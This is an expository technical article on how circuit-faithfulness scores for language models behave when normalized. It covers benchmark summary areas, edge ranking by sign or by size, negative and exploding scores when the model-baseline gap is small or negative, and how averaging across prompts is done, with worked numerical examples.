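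Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use the same 85% threshold and state that they do not clip values above 100%. This makes little difference to their results, since their two circuits overshoot by 3.0 and 1.3 percentage points and would also pass a symmetrical test that allowed 85% to 115%. Leaving values unclipped is still better practice, because readers can then apply such a test.

The two areas that summarize the score across circuit sizes in the MIB benchmark correspond to these two aims. Writing S(k) for the score of a circuit with a proportion k of the model's edges, Mueller and colleagues define them as

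CPR = ∫ S(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − S(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, rewards high scores. CMD, the *integrated circuit–model distance*, penalizes any departure from 1, so its best value is 0. A method whose circuits score 130% at every size has a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3, while one whose circuits always score 70% has a CPR of 0.7 and the same CMD. If the score is 130% over half the range of sizes and 70% over the other half, CPR is a perfect-looking 1.0 and CMD is still 0.3.

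Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that encourage a behaviour and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. The distinction affects how methods compare. One method in the benchmark learns which edges can be removed while keeping the model's output the same. It is competitive on CMD but less so on CPR. They consider this unsurprising because the method was not designed to select only edges that help.

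Even for the first aim, CPR has a weakness: it depends on the size of the opposition. In the additive example, the same supporting components score 125% against an opposition of 1 and 500% against an opposition of 4. CPR can therefore rank methods on one model and task, but a higher value on another task is not evidence that the method found a larger share of the supporting components there.

### Choosing edges by sign or by size

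Most of the circuits in the benchmark start from an estimate of how much each edge matters. A common method is *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced. It uses gradients to estimate how the metric would change if an edge carried its corrupted value, without a separate run for every edge. The estimate is positive for an edge that helps the task and negative for one that hinders it. A researcher can rank edges by this signed value or by its absolute size.

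Hanna and colleagues rank components by absolute value. They note that choosing the highest signed values would give a better-performing circuit but would discard components that matter because they hurt performance. They want the circuit to be *complete*, meaning that it includes every important component, even those that inhibit the answer. They argue that many different circuits can reach the same score, whereas a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be nearly unique.

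Ranking by size doesn't guarantee completeness. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks asks for the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds". A variant of EAP-IG found a 2,000-edge circuit that fully matched the model on this task, while circuits found by actually ablating each edge fell short. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because the variant may have missed important heads that work against the answer. If so, its circuit is a real example of one that scores 100% by cancellation.

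The benchmark uses signed ranking for CPR and absolute ranking for CMD. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to the competition built on the benchmark, report baseline results under both rules, with edge estimates from EAP-IG in each case:

| Model and task | CPR, signed ranking | CMD, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.49 | 0.031 |
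| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 2.27 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 5.62 | 0.066 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.06 | 0.185 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.88 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.91 | 0.046 |

With signed ranking, the average score exceeds 100% in every row. For Gemma-2 on IOI it is 562%. That average includes the complete model, the largest of the ten circuit sizes, which scores exactly 100% and has a quarter of the weight, so the smaller circuits must average about 720%. With absolute ranking, scores differ from 100% by an average of 6.6 percentage points, so the average score lies between about 93% and 107%.

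The additive model explains the difference. Signed ranking adds the supporting edges first, so the score climbs towards P/(P − N) as the circuit grows. It returns to 1 only when the opposing edges are added. Absolute ranking mixes supporting and opposing edges from the start.

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that ranking edges by absolute size sometimes admits too many opposing edges, so they tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest supporting edges and filling the rest by absolute size. Combined with an optimization method that chose a connected set of edges, this lowered CMD on four of the six test sets. The gains were small, and the largest change was for the worse, from 0.066 to 0.076 for Gemma-2 on IOI. The best share also varied between models and tasks, so they had to tune it separately for each.

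The estimated sign of an edge is uncertain. When the estimates were recomputed on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI took both positive and negative values. A filter meant to address this kept only edges whose estimates stayed clearly on one side of a threshold. On the validation sets, it raised CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CPR rose from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285, putting the circuit about eleven times as far from the model.

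## What does a score below zero mean?

A negative score means that the circuit and the full model lie on opposite sides of the baseline. Most people read it as the case where the circuit does worse than the baseline and the full model does better. The score is also negative when the full model does worse than the baseline and the circuit does better than both.

The circuit in the first section scored −25% for the usual reason, which is that it fell below the baseline. But suppose the baseline is 3, the model is at 1 and the circuit is at 4. The score is then (4 − 3)/(1 − 3), or −50%, even though the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does on either prompt.

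### The sign of the gap

The difference between the two cases is the sign of the gap, Δ. A negative gap means that the model does worse on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. Together with the position of the circuit, this gives six cases:

| | Circuit below both reference points | Circuit between them | Circuit above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive gap** (model above baseline) | Below 0%: the circuit does worse than the baseline | 0–100%: the circuit recovers part of the model's improvement | Above 100%: the circuit does better than the model |
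| **Negative gap** (model below baseline) | Above 100%: the circuit does worse than the model | 0–100%: the circuit does better than the model and reproduces part of its decline | Below 0%: the circuit does better than the baseline |

In both rows, a score of exactly 0% means the circuit equals the baseline, and 100% means it equals the model. But in the formula S = 1 + raw error / Δ, a negative Δ reverses the scale, so an overshoot lowers the score and an undershoot raises it. Ranking circuits by S then puts the ones that do worst on the task at the top.

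The bottom left cell is the easiest to misread. Because the gap is negative, a score of 130% means that the circuit underperforms the model. Readers will probably assume that it outperforms the model, perhaps by omitting components that oppose the right answer. A rule that accepts any score of at least 85% would accept this circuit and any circuit that performed even worse.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports scores with their signs and interprets a negative one as "a behavioral inversion rather than a measurement error", in which the circuit falls below the corrupted run. That interpretation is correct only when the gap is positive. The toolkit also computes a different ratio, which compares a circuit with random subgraphs and other alternatives of equal size, and it prints a flag instead of a number when that ratio's denominator is zero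 or negative. It makes sense to do the same when the gap is zero or negative.

### How a circuit can do worse than the baseline

It may seem odd that a circuit could do worse than a model with everything ablated. The additive model from the previous section shows how. If the circuit keeps P_in of the supporting contributions and N_in of the opposing ones, its score is

S = (P_in − N_in) / (P − N).

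With a positive gap, the score is negative whenever the circuit keeps more opposition than support. The lowest possible score is −N/(P − N), which occurs when the circuit keeps all the opposition and none of the support. With P = 5, this is −67% when N = 2 and −400% when N = 4. Stronger opposition widens the range of possible scores in both directions.

If N is larger than P, the gap is negative, which reverses the ranking of circuits by score. With P = 2 and N = 5, a circuit with every helpful component and no harmful ones scores 2/(−3), or −67%, the lowest possible score. On such a prompt, a researcher who selects edges because they raise the metric will lower the score.

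### Three marketing questions

Wu and Barez give three real cases, all multiple-choice marketing questions drawn at random from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They tested circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. The third question served earlier as an example of position bias. The metric is again the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the corrupted prompt keeps the options but not the question.

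| Question | Edges in circuit | Model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Gap | Score from these values | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.22 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.43 | −1.53 | −1.57 |

The recomputed scores differ slightly from the reported ones because the inputs are rounded to two decimals. For example, the unrounded values for question 2 could give a score from about 1.30 to 1.43.

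Question 1 has a positive gap and a circuit above both reference points, so 215% is an ordinary overshoot. The model gets this question wrong. Its value of −0.04 means the correct option is below the average of the wrong ones, so at least one wrong option must be more probable. The circuit leans towards the correct option, so it does better on the question than the model but is a poor copy of it. The score is so high partly because the gap is only 0.12.

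On question 2, the gap is negative and the circuit falls below both reference points. The circuit is 0.08 below the model, so its score of 132% only looks like a milder version of the overshoot on question 1. The circuit has about 65% of the model's edges and matches the model fairly closely.

On question 3 the gap is positive and the circuit is below both reference points, so the negative score has its usual meaning. The model is nearly certain of the right answer, while the circuit gives that answer less probability than the average wrong one. Wu and Barez attribute the score to numerical instability caused by the model's good performance on the corrupted prompt. This is only partly fair. The high baseline does make the score more extreme, since dividing the circuit's value by the model's without subtracting a baseline would give −14%. But the circuit really has failed on this question,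 and the gap is the largest of the three.

None of the three circuits falls in the remaining misleading cell, where the gap is negative and the circuit is above the baseline. A circuit with a value of 0.50 on question 2 would fall there. It would score (0.50 − 0.39)/(−0.22), or −50%, even though it does better than the model does with or without the question. Wu and Barez propose a bounded measure instead, which gives the three actual circuits 0, 0.68 and 0.

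### Why a model can do well on a corrupted prompt

A corrupted prompt is supposed to remove whatever the model needs to answer, but the one for question 2 evidently didn't. With this metric, any value above one third means the correct option is more probable than the three wrong ones combined, so at 0.39 the model picks the right answer without seeing the question.

One possible reason is position bias. Suppose that a model given no question assigns option A a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.10. If A is correct, the baseline is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If B, C or D is correct, it is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. These values average zero over the four positions, so the bias cancels out across a test whose correct answers are spread evenly over them, but not on any single question.

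The gap can be negative even when the model answers correctly. Suppose A is correct, but the real question makes this model less sure, so A's probability drops to 0.55 and the others rise to 0.15 each. The metric falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the gap is −0.20, though the model answers A both times.

The content of the options can also give away the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the choices alone. The model scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Earlier work had found that picking the odd one out often succeeds on these questions. The fine-tuning result shows that the choices contain information a model can be trained to exploit. It is weaker evidence about Llama on marketing questions, since nobody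 trained that model to answer without the question.

Other kinds of corruption protect better against a negative gap. Nikankin and colleagues use corrupted prompts that have a different answer from the clean prompt, and they measure the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the corrupted prompt's. If the model gets both prompts right, this difference is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one, so the gap is positive. Nikankin and colleagues write that normalization "typically constrains faithfulness to a [0.0, 1.0] range". A positive gap does not guarantee that range, but it does rule out the bottom row of the table.

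Negative gaps also seem to be uncommon on the standard small tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement, IOI and year completion, and found them only "in very rare cases". One in three of the marketing questions had a negative gap. That sample is far too small to estimate a rate, but it suggests that experience with the small tasks may not carry over to exam questions.

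### A wrong model is not the same as a negative gap

Wu and colleagues say a negative gap means the model is more likely to give the wrong answer. This is true if the model has no preference for the right answer on the corrupted prompt, because anything below that baseline must favour the wrong one. But it isn't always true. The gap is positive on marketing question 1, where the model is wrong, and negative in the position-bias example, where the model is right.

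Checking whether the model is right therefore takes a separate measurement. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the *margin*, the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the strongest alternative. The margin is positive when the model chose correctly and negative when it made an error. A positive value of the average used by Wu and Barez doesn't show that the model chose correctly, because one wrong option can still score highest if the other two are improbable enough. The value of 0.17 therefore doesn't show whether the model gets question 2 right when it sees the question.

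A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's mistakes, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares the circuit's choice with the model's choice rather than the correct label. The model is also the target for the normalized score, since only a circuit that equals the model scores 100%. Anyone who reads higher scores as better is judging the circuit against the correct label instead.

### Negative scores without a baseline

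A negative score has a different meaning when a paper doesn't subtract a baseline. In the plain ratio that Miller and colleagues use, it means that the circuit and the model prefer different answers. If the model prefers the right answer, the circuit gives the wrong one a higher logit, and vice versa. Miller and colleagues remark that scores below 0% or above 100% would have made the original IOI researchers much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

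A circuit can score below zero without a baseline and above zero with one. In subject–verb agreement, with the model at 4 and the baseline at −4, a circuit at −1 ranks the wrong verb above the right one. It scores −25% without the baseline and 37.5% with it. The reverse can happen on marketing question 3, where a circuit with a value of 0.40 would certainly choose the right option. It would score 42% without a baseline and −30% with one, because the model's value is above 0.40 when it is given only the options.

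### A circuit borrowed from another sentence

Wu and colleagues report a case in which even the sign of the score can't be determined without the baseline. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each of many subject-verb agreement sentences, then ran sentences through circuits found on other sentences. Their metric was the probability of verbs that agree in number with the subject minus the probability of verbs that don't.

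The borrowed circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should be plural. It was applied to "The teachers the parent", which could continue as "The teachers the parent likes". The corrupted version of this second sentence ends in "parents". The circuits for the two sentences each had somewhat over 700 edges, but only about 13% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

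On the "parent" sentence, the value was 0.120 for the full model and 0.072 for the sentence's own circuit. With the circuit from the "senators" sentence, it was −0.224, so the preference switched to the wrong verb. The exchange did less damage on the "senators" sentence, where the value fell from 0.353 in the full model to 0.257 with the circuit from the "parent" sentence.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. (They describe the intended direction as plural, although "parent" calls for a singular verb.) But they don't give the value for the corrupted prompt, and without it nobody can compute the normalized score or tell which way the circuit pushed. The word "parents" calls for a plural verb, so the baseline on this metric is probably negative. If it is −0.10, the circuit scores −56% and moved the output the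 wrong way. If it is −0.40, the circuit scores 34% and moved the output the right way, though not far enough to change the verb. If it is about −0.22, the score is zero, which would mean the circuit carried no usable information about the change from "parents" to "parent".

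## Why does the score blow up when the model barely beats the baseline?

The score divides the circuit's raw error by the gap, so when the model barely beats the baseline, a trivial error becomes an enormous percentage. Subtracting 1 from the formula isolates the effect:

S − 1 = raw error / Δ.

Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.1 away from the model's. That changes the odds between the two answers by only about 10%, but the score depends on the gap:

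| Gap, in logits | Score if the circuit is 0.1 below the model | Score if the circuit is 0.1 above the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.5% | 102.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 150% |
| 0.02 | −400% | 600% |

The circuit matches the model equally closely in every row. In the last row, the full model's odds are only 2% better than the baseline's, so an error of 0.1 is five times the whole effect under study.

### Errors in the measurements

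The score depends on three measurements, and an error in any of them matters more when the gap is small. An error in m(C) affects only the numerator and shifts the score by that error divided by the gap. The baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the measured baseline is too high by ε, both shrink by ε, while the raw error stays the same because it doesn't involve the baseline. The score becomes

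S = 1 + raw error / (Δ − ε).

If the model beats the baseline by 0.2 and a circuit is 0.1 below the model, the circuit should score 50%. It scores 33% if the measured baseline is 0.05 too high, and 60% if it is 0.05 too low. If the measured baseline is 0.25 too high, the measured gap between model and baseline turns negative and the circuit scores 300%. With a true gap of 4 and the circuit still 0.1 below the model, an error of 0.05 in either direction moves the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

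If a circuit's raw metric value exactly matches the full model's, an error in the baseline leaves its score at 100%, but an error in the full model's value, m(M), changes the score. For example, if the true gap between the full model and the baseline is 0.2 and m(M) is measured 0.05 too high, this perfect circuit scores 0.2/0.25, or 80%.

These errors come from choices that could have gone differently, such as which prompts are in the test set, which corrupted prompt goes with each one and which sentences supply the average activations. Rerunning the model normally adds no error, because the same prompt gives the same logits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, similarly argue that finding circuits is a statistical problem, because a component's causal effect varied greatly between inputs even when they computed it exactly for each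 one.

### What makes a gap small

One cause is that the model can't do the task. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies how seven language models balance parentheses, and reports no circuit for six of its 28 combinations of model and sub-task because the model's accuracy was zero. Excluding these cases is sensible, but accuracy is only a rough guide to the gap between the model and the baseline. A model that always ranks the right answer second has zero accuracy but may still have a large gap, and a model that is right 1% of the time may have almost no gap.

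The gap can also be small because the prompt is ambiguous. "The sheep in the field" can continue with "is" or "are", so if the baseline is near zero, the gap will be too. With probability differences, the gap can be small even when the grammar is clear. After "The doctors from the cities", the next word could be "who", "and" or a comma instead of a verb. If all verbs together have a probability of 0.02 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, the gap can't exceed 0.04, even if the model gives all of that probability to the correct verb form for each prompt.

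Finally, the corrupted prompt may still contain the answer, or enough information to favor it. Wu and Barez's corrupted exam questions keep their answer options, which still influence the model's choice. A subtler case can arise in the year-completion task, where Wu and colleagues change the starting year to one that ends in 01. This makes many more endings valid for a war that began in 1341, but makes almost no difference for one that began in 1302. In the second case, the gap would be close to zero even for a model that does the task perfectly.

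### One prompt or the whole dataset

If the gap between the model and the baseline is small on one prompt but large on the others, the model still has a behaviour to explain, and only that prompt's score is affected. When the average gap over the whole dataset is small, there is usually nothing for a circuit to explain, because changing the decisive information barely changes what the model does. The exception is when large positive and negative gaps cancel, which position bias can cause.

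*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures how much the score varies by chance. For each test set of 200 prompts, it draws 2,000 pairs of resamples, scores the same circuit on both members of each pair, and records the 95th percentile of the differences. The median across datasets was 5.6 percentage points. On one dataset, a task variant called 2-colour-box run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model, so the 95th percentile was about 122 points, which is more than the whole gap between the two.

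Researchers can check for this problem by resampling the gap. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar ratio, the average effect of an intervention divided by that of a reference intervention that restores activations from the correct prompt. The denominator was positive in every resample, which rules out division by zero and a change of sign. But a positive denominator can still be small enough to make the ratio unstable, so reporting its range would also help.

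Sometimes researchers want a gap near zero. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies token sequences that make a model switch language, and uses scrambled sequences as a control. The clean and corrupted logit differences for the scrambled sequences are nearly identical, so a score expressed as a percentage of that gap would swing enormously with any fluctuation. The paper plots the logit differences instead, and the control curve stays flat at every layer.

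### One sentence in GPT-2

The most detailed study of small gaps on single prompts is by Wu and colleagues, who wanted to explain Miller and colleagues' finding that scores differ greatly between prompts. They found that scores varied widely even when each sentence had its own circuit. The variation therefore can't be explained just by the usual practice of choosing one circuit by averaging over many prompts, which produces a circuit that suits some prompts better than others.

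They chose the edges with a modified version of EAP-IG called CEAP. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps (200 here) and estimate how much each edge contributes to the change in the metric. EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how far the edge's activation moved during it, which makes the estimates more consistent between samples of the data.

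Their main example uses GPT-2 small and subject–verb agreement sentences with two plural nouns, such as "The doctors from the cities". The corrupted version makes the first noun singular. The metric is again a difference in probabilities, and each circuit has a target size of 826 edges, about 2.5% of the model's total. Wu and colleagues report *unfaithfulness*, defined as

U = |1 − S| = |raw error| / |Δ|,

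so 0 is the best value. Most of the sentences had low unfaithfulness, but for sentence 78 it was about 20. That corresponds to a score of about 2,100% or −1,900%, since the absolute value hides the direction. At 31 edges, the unfaithfulness of the same sentence was only 0.267, and as the circuit grew it shot up to about 80.

A probability difference lies between −1 and 1, so the raw error can't exceed 2, and an unfaithfulness of 80 requires a gap of at most 2/80, or 0.025. Changing the subject of sentence 78 from singular to plural therefore changed the model's probability difference by at most 2.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the change was so small. The second noun, which is plural in both versions, may make a plural verb more likely either way, or the model may put most of its probability on words other than verbs.

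### Why adding edges can make the score worse

One would expect a circuit to approach the model steadily as it gains edges. The additive model from the earlier sections shows why it may not. Suppose there are five edges, which contribute +0.10, −0.09, +0.06, −0.04 and −0.02. The total, and so the gap, is 0.01. Adding the edges in order of absolute size gives:

| Edges in the circuit | Sum of contributions | Score | Unfaithfulness | Worst value at this size or larger |
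|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1,000% | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 700% | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 300% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The two-edge circuit matches the model perfectly by coincidence, and the third edge destroys the match.

Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation. A circuit computes a function of its input, and a single sentence tests that function at one point, where a very poor circuit can happen to agree with the model. As the circuit gains edges, its function may move closer to the model's overall but further from it on that sentence.

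They therefore define *pessimistic unfaithfulness*, shown in the last column of the table, as the worst value at a given size or any larger one. This measure can never rise as the circuit grows, so a small circuit doesn't score well just because it matched by chance. It also reduces noise when they compare sentences. They take the maximum over the sizes they tested, which for IOI in GPT-2 small went up to 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model.

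Pessimistic unfaithfulness is useful for studying a method that produces a series of circuits, but it is a strange way to describe a single circuit. The 31-edge circuit for sentence 78 has an ordinary unfaithfulness of 0.267 and a pessimistic unfaithfulness of about 80, and the pessimistic value comes entirely from larger circuits. A researcher with only one circuit, such as the 26-head IOI circuit, can't calculate pessimistic unfaithfulness without deciding how to enlarge the circuit. The assumption that a larger circuit is closer to the model overall is plausible for circuits that cover most of the important edges, but less certain for very small ones.

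### How the error changes with the gap

To find out whether small gaps cause the extreme values, Wu and colleagues ranked the sentences by the size of their gap and compared this order with their order by unfaithfulness and by absolute raw error. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unfaithfulness correlated negatively with the gap, so sentences with smaller gaps tended to have worse scores. Absolute raw error correlated positively with the gap, so the same sentences tended to have smaller raw errors. Both comparisons used the pessimistic versions.

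The gap is the denominator of unfaithfulness, so the negative correlation would appear even if the raw error had nothing to do with the gap. The positive correlation is more informative because it shows that the circuits for small-gap sentences don't usually depart further from the model in absolute terms. Together, the two correlations suggest that the raw error shrinks along with the gap, but more slowly. For example, if the gap fell from 0.4 to 0.01 and the raw error fell from 0.04 to 0.01, unfaithfulness would rise from 0.1 to 1.

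Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis on subject–verb agreement, IOI and year completion, using many sentence templates and circuit sizes, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The correlation between unfaithfulness and the gap was negative wherever it was statistically significant, except in a few very small circuits. Many other correlations were not significant, which Wu and colleagues attribute to templates on which every sentence already has a faithful circuit, leaving little variation to explain.

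The correlation between raw error and gap had more exceptions. One agreement template went against the trend, but it had only 11 sentences. In year completion, the raw error tended to rise with the gap and then fall, so Wu and colleagues left out sentences with gaps beyond the first 70% of each template's range. Leaving them out weakens the claim that raw error generally rises with the gap, but it matters less for the claim they care about, that sentences with small gaps don't usually have large raw errors.

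The results were similar with ordinary unfaithfulness, though noisier. They also mostly held for circuits chosen by averaging over all the sentences of a template, which is closer to common practice. The exceptions were again in year completion, where the circuits for different sentences have less in common.

### Selective contribution scaling

Wu and colleagues found that when the gap is smaller, the most important edges lose much of their contribution while the minor edges lose little, which they call *selective contribution scaling*. If every edge's contribution instead shrank in proportion to the gap, a circuit of fixed size would miss the same proportion of the behaviour on every sentence, and unfaithfulness wouldn't depend on the gap.

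Suppose a circuit contains the 800 strongest edges, and add up the absolute contributions inside and outside it for two sentences:

| | Inside the circuit | Outside the circuit | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a large gap | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Sentence with a small gap | 0.09 | 0.06 | 60% |

From the first sentence to the second, the amount outside the circuit falls from 0.10 to 0.06, so the raw error will probably be smaller. But the share outside rises from 10% to 40%, so the error is larger relative to the behaviour. This would produce both correlations that Wu and colleagues found.

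Wu and colleagues support the explanation with three further rank correlations. Sentences with smaller gaps tend to have importance spread further down the ranking of edges. When importance is more spread out, a circuit of fixed size tends to contain a smaller share of it, and circuits with a smaller share tend to have higher unfaithfulness. The second correlation is almost a matter of arithmetic, so the first is the main finding. They also compare sentence 78 with sentence 79, which has the same template and a much larger gap, and see the predicted pattern in the two rankings.

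Wu and colleagues relate this to *sparse coding* in neuroscience, the idea that a few specialized neurons respond strongly to a particular stimulus while the rest hardly react. On this view, the main edges of an agreement circuit respond to whether the subject is singular or plural, and the minor edges change little. They expect other normalized measures to vary in the same way in any system with this property.

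This evidence is correlational, and selective scaling may not be the only cause of extreme scores. The score depends on the signs of the contributions, which the share of importance ignores. In the five-edge example, the first three edges have 81% of the total absolute importance, but the circuit still scores 700% because the edges it lacks all oppose the answer. The positive correlation between raw error and gap suggests that such cancellation between large contributions is not the usual reason for a small gap, though it could still be the reason on an individual sentence, including sentence 78.

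### Are extreme scores harmless?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between sentences is "largely benign", because the extreme values often come from the definition of unfaithfulness rather than from defects in the circuits. Their results justify ignoring the size of a score like 2,100%, because a circuit with that score may be very close to the model in absolute terms, and the correlations suggest that it usually is.

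An extreme score doesn't mean the circuit is good, either. An unfaithfulness of 20 means the circuit's error is 20 times as large as the effect of changing the prompt, so the circuit has not reproduced that effect. But the effect may be too small to matter, in which case the sentence is a poor test of any circuit. The good result for sentence 78 at 31 edges is as unreliable as the terrible one at 826 edges.

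Wu and colleagues write that extreme unfaithfulness doesn't mean the circuit's logits differ wildly from the model's, but for agreement sentences they measured probabilities, which can hide large logit differences. If plural verbs have a total probability of 0.0175 and singular verbs 0.0025, the difference is 0.015. A circuit that swaps these values has a raw error of only 0.03, even though it has reversed the model's preference, a change of nearly 4 logits if each group of verbs counts as a single answer. On sentences where the model hardly expects a verb, both the gap and the raw error will tend to be small simply because the probabilities are small. The IOI results are better evidence because they use logit differences and show the same general trends.

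The correlations are least conclusive for prompts with ordinary gaps. They compare sentences with different gaps, and don't explain why two sentences with the same gap would have different scores. When the gaps are equal, the sentence with higher unfaithfulness has the larger raw error, so Wu and colleagues' claim that comparing unfaithfulness between sentences doesn't reveal which circuit better recovers the model's behaviour is too strong in that case. If the gap is 0.5 for both sentences and one circuit scores 95% while the other scores 30%, the first differs from the model by 0.025 and the second by 0.35.

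The raw error tends to rise with the gap, so the largest raw errors, positive or negative, may be on prompts with unremarkable scores. A score of 600% with a gap of 0.01 is a raw error of 0.05, while a score of 75% with a gap of 0.8 is a raw error of −0.20, four times the size. Someone who sorts by score to find defective circuits would examine the first and probably skip the second.

The evidence also comes from two small models and from sentences built on templates, where most gaps are large. Wu and Barez found that scores on astronomy exam questions fluctuated widely with circuit size, even when averaged over 152 questions. Small gaps probably explain some of this, but they can't explain every bad score on exam questions, because the circuit for the third marketing question failed despite a fairly large gap.

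## Should one divide for each prompt or average first?

A researcher can combine the results for many prompts into one score by dividing for each prompt and averaging the quotients, which gives the *mean of ratios*, or by averaging the metrics over all the prompts and dividing once, which gives the *ratio of means*. For one circuit tested on a whole dataset, averaging first is usually safer, because a single prompt with a tiny gap can distort the mean of ratios. But the ratio of means mostly reflects the prompts with large gaps, and it can also become extreme if negative gaps bring the average gap close to zero.

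### How the two scores are related

For prompt i, let Δᵢ be the gap and let rᵢ = mᵢ(C) − mᵢ(∅) be the amount the circuit recovers. The prompt's own score is then Sᵢ = rᵢ/Δᵢ. With n prompts,

mean of ratios = (1/n) · Σ (rᵢ/Δᵢ)

ratio of means = Σ rᵢ / Σ Δᵢ.

The second formula has sums in place of averages because the factor 1/n cancels. Since rᵢ = Δᵢ·Sᵢ, it is the same as

ratio of means = Σ wᵢ·Sᵢ, with wᵢ = Δᵢ / Σ Δⱼ.

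The ratio of means is therefore also an average of the per-prompt scores, but each prompt's weight is its share of the total gap. The mean of ratios gives every prompt the same weight, 1/n. Take three prompts:

| Prompt | Gap | Recovered | Raw error | Score | Weight in the ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% | 49.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 90% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 500% | 1.2% |

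The mean of ratios is (90 + 90 + 500)/3, or 227%, which is far from any prompt's score. The ratio of means is 7.7/8.1, or 95%. It is above 90% because the overshoot on the third prompt offsets one of the undershoots.

The difference between the two scores depends on whether prompts with larger gaps score higher or lower:

ratio of means − mean of ratios = cov(S, Δ) / average gap.

Here cov(S, Δ) is the covariance, which is positive if scores tend to rise with the gap and negative if they tend to fall. The two dataset scores are equal if all the gaps are the same or the scores have no linear relation to the gaps. The order of dividing and averaging also doesn't matter when researchers average over circuit sizes on the same prompts, as the MIB benchmark does, because the gap is the same at every size.

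### Negative gaps in the total

If every gap is positive, the ratio of means is a weighted average of the per-prompt scores, so it lies between the lowest and the highest. A prompt with a negative gap gets a negative weight when the total gap is positive, and the ratio can then fall outside that range.

Suppose a dataset has two prompts with gaps of 4 and −3, and the circuit recovers 3.6 on the first and −1.5 on the second. The per-prompt scores are 90% and 50%. The circuit recovers 2.1 in total and the total gap is 1, so the ratio of means is 210%, which is higher than either per-prompt score. If the second gap is −3.9 and the circuit still scores 50% on that prompt, the total gap is only 0.1 and the ratio of means is 1,650%. The mean of ratios is 70% in both cases.

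Averaging first therefore protects against a tiny gap on one prompt, but not against a tiny total, which position bias can cause in multiple-choice tests. The 70% isn't a good summary either, because a score means something different when the gap is negative. On such a dataset, it makes more sense to score prompts with positive gaps separately from those with negative gaps.

### Why the mean of ratios may never settle

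The mean of ratios may not become more reliable as researchers add prompts, although averages usually do. Suppose gaps close to zero occur with density p, so that a proportion of about p·ε of the prompts have a gap between 0 and a small number ε. Suppose also the circuit still recovers an amount c on those prompts. A prompt then scores above t if its gap is below c/t, which happens for a proportion of about p·c/t of the prompts.

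This proportion falls slowly. Scores between 2,000% and 4,000% are half as common as scores between 1,000% and 2,000%, but they are twice as large, so both bands add the same amount to the average. Every further doubling adds that amount again. In terms of the gap x, the prompts with gaps between ε and some larger limit δ contribute

∫ (c/x)·p dx = p·c·ln(δ/ε),

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The average has no finite expected value.

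Negative gaps produce huge negative scores alongside the huge positive ones, but in a finite sample the two don't reliably cancel. For example, the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows the *Cauchy distribution*, which has no mean. The average of any number of independent draws from it has the same distribution as one draw. If prompt scores followed this distribution, an average over a thousand independent prompts would be as erratic as the score of a single prompt.

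Real gaps rarely average zero, but a normal variable has some density at zero whatever its mean, so the mean only affects how soon the problem shows up. If gaps average 4 logits with a standard deviation of 1, about one prompt in 370,000 has a gap within 0.01 of zero, and most researchers will never see one. If they average 1 logit with the same standard deviation, about one prompt in 200 does. The ratio of means remains stable on this second dataset because, over 152 prompts, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.08, which puts the average about twelve standard errors from zero.

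The mean of ratios over a fixed set of prompts is finite unless one of the gaps is exactly zero, but its value may depend mostly on the few smallest gaps that happen to be in the set.

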